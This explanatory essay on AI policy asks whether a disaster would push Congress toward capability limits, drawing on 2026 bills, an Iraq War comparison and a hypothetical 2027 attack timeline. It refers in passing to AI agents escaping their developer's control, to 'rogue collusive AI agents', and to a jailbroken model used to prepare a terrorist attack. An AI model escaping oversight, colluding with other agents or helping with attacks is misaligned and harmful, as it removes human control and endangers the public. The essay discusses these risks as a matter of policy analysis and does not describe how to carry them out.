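Much of the political reaction followed this logic. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover model containment. In September a coalition cited the summer's incidents in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) and asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, warned of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and wanted independent monitors inside companies.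 California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards," Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but more than four months later Congress had not passed a law in response. Nobody had died, and most voters had probably never heard of Hugging Face.

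Different events point to different remedies:

| What happened | Most direct remedy | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker used an ordinary account on a hosted model | Identity checks and a duty to report suspicious users | Access control |
| An attacker jailbroke the model | Better safeguards | Hardening |
| An attacker downloaded an open-weight model | Rules against publishing the weights of dangerous models | Capability limit |
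| Agents escaped their developer's control | Better containment, or limits on development | Hardening or capability limit |

Congress might not match the remedy to the event. Anthropic's bill covers weapons, cyberattacks and runaway models with a single power, and the three main bills also give the regulator a general power over dangerous models. A terrorist attack could therefore help pass a law that legislators drafted with escaped agents in mind. An escape seems less likely to lead to identity checks, because it would be hard to explain how checking customers' passports would contain a company's own agents.

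### Would a disaster bring restraint?

In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is an event that does limited harm and persuades people to prevent something worse. Some people who fear advanced AI expect one to be more persuasive than their arguments have been, because a disaster would be hard to deny and everyone would know that everyone else had seen it. They have in mind a response like New Zealand's ban on most semi-automatic guns, which came four weeks after the Christchurch shootings.

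Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is a fantasy to expect a disaster alone to build support for limits on AI. They argue that people would recognize it as a warning only if they already understood the danger, so campaigners have to persuade them beforehand. Suppose an AI system that controlled hospital equipment killed patients in several cities. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and the next such event would shock them less.

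This argument is strongest for accidents with scattered victims. It is weaker for a sudden attack whose perpetrators boast about it, though even then the public might blame the terrorists and think little about their software. The polls also suggest that AI's critics have already built some public support, since most Americans favor regulation.

Researchers who want to halt the development of more capable AI have tried to specify the conditions for a warning shot. The event has to come early enough for a response to matter, and it has to be sudden, shocking and worse than people expected. People must attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development as a result. Someone must also have a credible policy ready.

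These conditions are hard to meet all at once. Five independent conditions, each with a 70 percent chance of holding, would all hold only about 17 percent of the time (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). The real conditions aren't independent, since a sudden attack is also more likely to shock people, so the true chance should be higher than such a calculation implies.

An engineered pandemic would probably be shocking enough to prompt limits on what AI can do, but investigators might not be able to show that AI was involved. It also might not turn people against AI, because scientists would be using AI to develop vaccines. Investigators could more easily connect AI to a cyberattack on a power grid, but the government might conclude that defenders needed better AI. In both cases, opponents of limits could plausibly argue for more capable AI, whereas nobody argued for more capable airliners after the 9/11 hijackings.

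Others reply that restraint doesn't require a disaster. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift in Washington after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, especially among Trump administration officials who had dismissed the risks. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to those employees. The act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. So far, though, these warnings have produced many drafts and one temporary shutdown, which is better evidence that proposals can be written without a disaster than that they can be passed without one.

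### The Iraq comparison

The invasion of Iraq is a reason to doubt that the response would fit the attack. Buck (2025) argues in *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* that September 11 empowered a group of officials and thinkers who had wanted for years to remove Saddam Hussein. George W. Bush had campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy, and his administration was divided. Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld wanted to use American power against hostile governments, while Colin Powell was wary of acting without allies and Condoleezza Rice concentrated on Russia and China.

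Iraq had nothing to do with the hijackings, but the attacks seemed to confirm the view of Cheney's faction that hostile governments and terrorists were an urgent danger. Cheney especially feared that terrorists would use biological weapons and, like many officials, believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no such weapons.

Buck concludes that a serious misuse of AI could strengthen people who mainly fear something else, such as AI systems that improve themselves and escape human control. They could argue, as Cheney's faction did, that the next disaster would be much larger. They might then get limits on AI capabilities that would not have stopped the attack that prompted them. Buck also warns that such a faction could choose bad policies or carry them out badly.

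The comparison has weaknesses. A commenter on *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* objects that it leaves out oil. Buck portrays the public as following its leaders, although many Americans had supported removing Saddam Hussein by force before the attacks. A president can also order an invasion with existing forces, whereas a lasting limit on AI would need a regulator, a way to measure capability and years of enforcement.

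It is also hard to predict which faction would benefit. Another commenter on the essay recalls when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model. Many people argued that the release strengthened the case for restricting exports of AI chips, but the commenter thinks it mostly helped opponents of restrictions by making the Biden administration's policies look ineffective. After an AI-assisted attack, people who want to slow AI would compete with officials who mainly fear China and with companies selling AI for defense. If the attackers had used a Chinese model, those officials would have an obvious advantage and might want American developers to move faster.

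### Fifteen months after an attack

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, terrorists kill 3,000 people in an American city. Within two days, investigators find that one of them had jailbroken an American company's hosted model and used it to prepare the attack. The attacker had no criminal record and had opened the account under their own name. If the government then moved at the speed it did after September 11, capability limits could enter at six points:

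1. March 1–3: the shutdown. In 2001 the FAA emptied the skies for about two days. Here the Commerce Department would order the model offline, perhaps under the export rules it used in June 2026, or the company would withdraw it first. The shutdown would become a lasting limit only if the company could not show that it had fixed the weakness. Officials would also have to act against equally capable rivals, since the next attacker could otherwise switch to one of them.

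2. March 9–12: the first drafts and the first money. The Justice Department sent Congress its surveillance proposals eight days after the attacks, and Bush signed the airline rescue three days later. Congress could protect AI companies from lawsuits on the condition that they stop training more capable models until the government approves. For that to happen, the companies would have to be in serious trouble within days, and Congress would have to drive a harder bargain than it did with the airlines.

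3. March 31–April 15: the first big votes. By this stage in 2001 the Senate had voted for federal screeners and Bush had signed the PATRIOT Act. Congress could take up a reintroduced MONITOR or SAFE act. Democrats will control both chambers, but they would normally need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and President Trump's signature. Legislators would also have to blame the model's abilities more than the company's failure to vet a customer. The attacker's clean record would help, since an identity check would have let them through.

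4. Around May 9: the main law. The aviation security law came 69 days after the attacks. Its AI counterpart would probably include identity checks, because the largest companies already run them. A limit could enter through a clause like the one in SAFE, which lets a regulator set bounds later. Members would then not have to vote for any particular limit, but they would have to trust the regulator with that power. The regulator would also need a better measure of capability than training operations or perplexity.

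5. July 2027 to early 2028: the deadlines. The TSA gave first priority to requirements that had deadlines. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect after 18 months, so if Congress kept that delay, bounds on growth would start in November 2028, around the presidential election. Identity checks could start much sooner. For a limit to catch up, Congress would have to give it an early date. A demonstration that a newly published open-weight model could do what the attacker's model did might persuade it to, though the result could be a ban on publishing weights rather than a limit on hosted models.

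6. Late November 2027 to mid-May 2028: the second round. Bush proposed the homeland security department almost nine months after the attacks and signed the law more than five months later. Congress authorized the use of force against Iraq in the same period. Proposals with only a loose connection to the attack would have their best chance here, including a general slowdown of AI. That would require public concern to last into the presidential primaries, and a president or a leading candidate who already wanted limits. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

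A temporary shutdown seems very likely in this scenario. The fourth route is the most plausible path to a lasting limit, because Congress often finds it easier to give an agency a power than to decide how the agency should use it. SAFE's emergency powers would also start almost immediately, so the government could block particular models long before it worked out how to limit the growth of capabilities.

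The scenario depends heavily on investigators finding the conversations within two days. If they took a year, they would find them in March 2028, during the primaries. Candidates would have a new issue, but Congress would probably have already passed its main law, and the agencies would have new powers and budgets to deal with something else.
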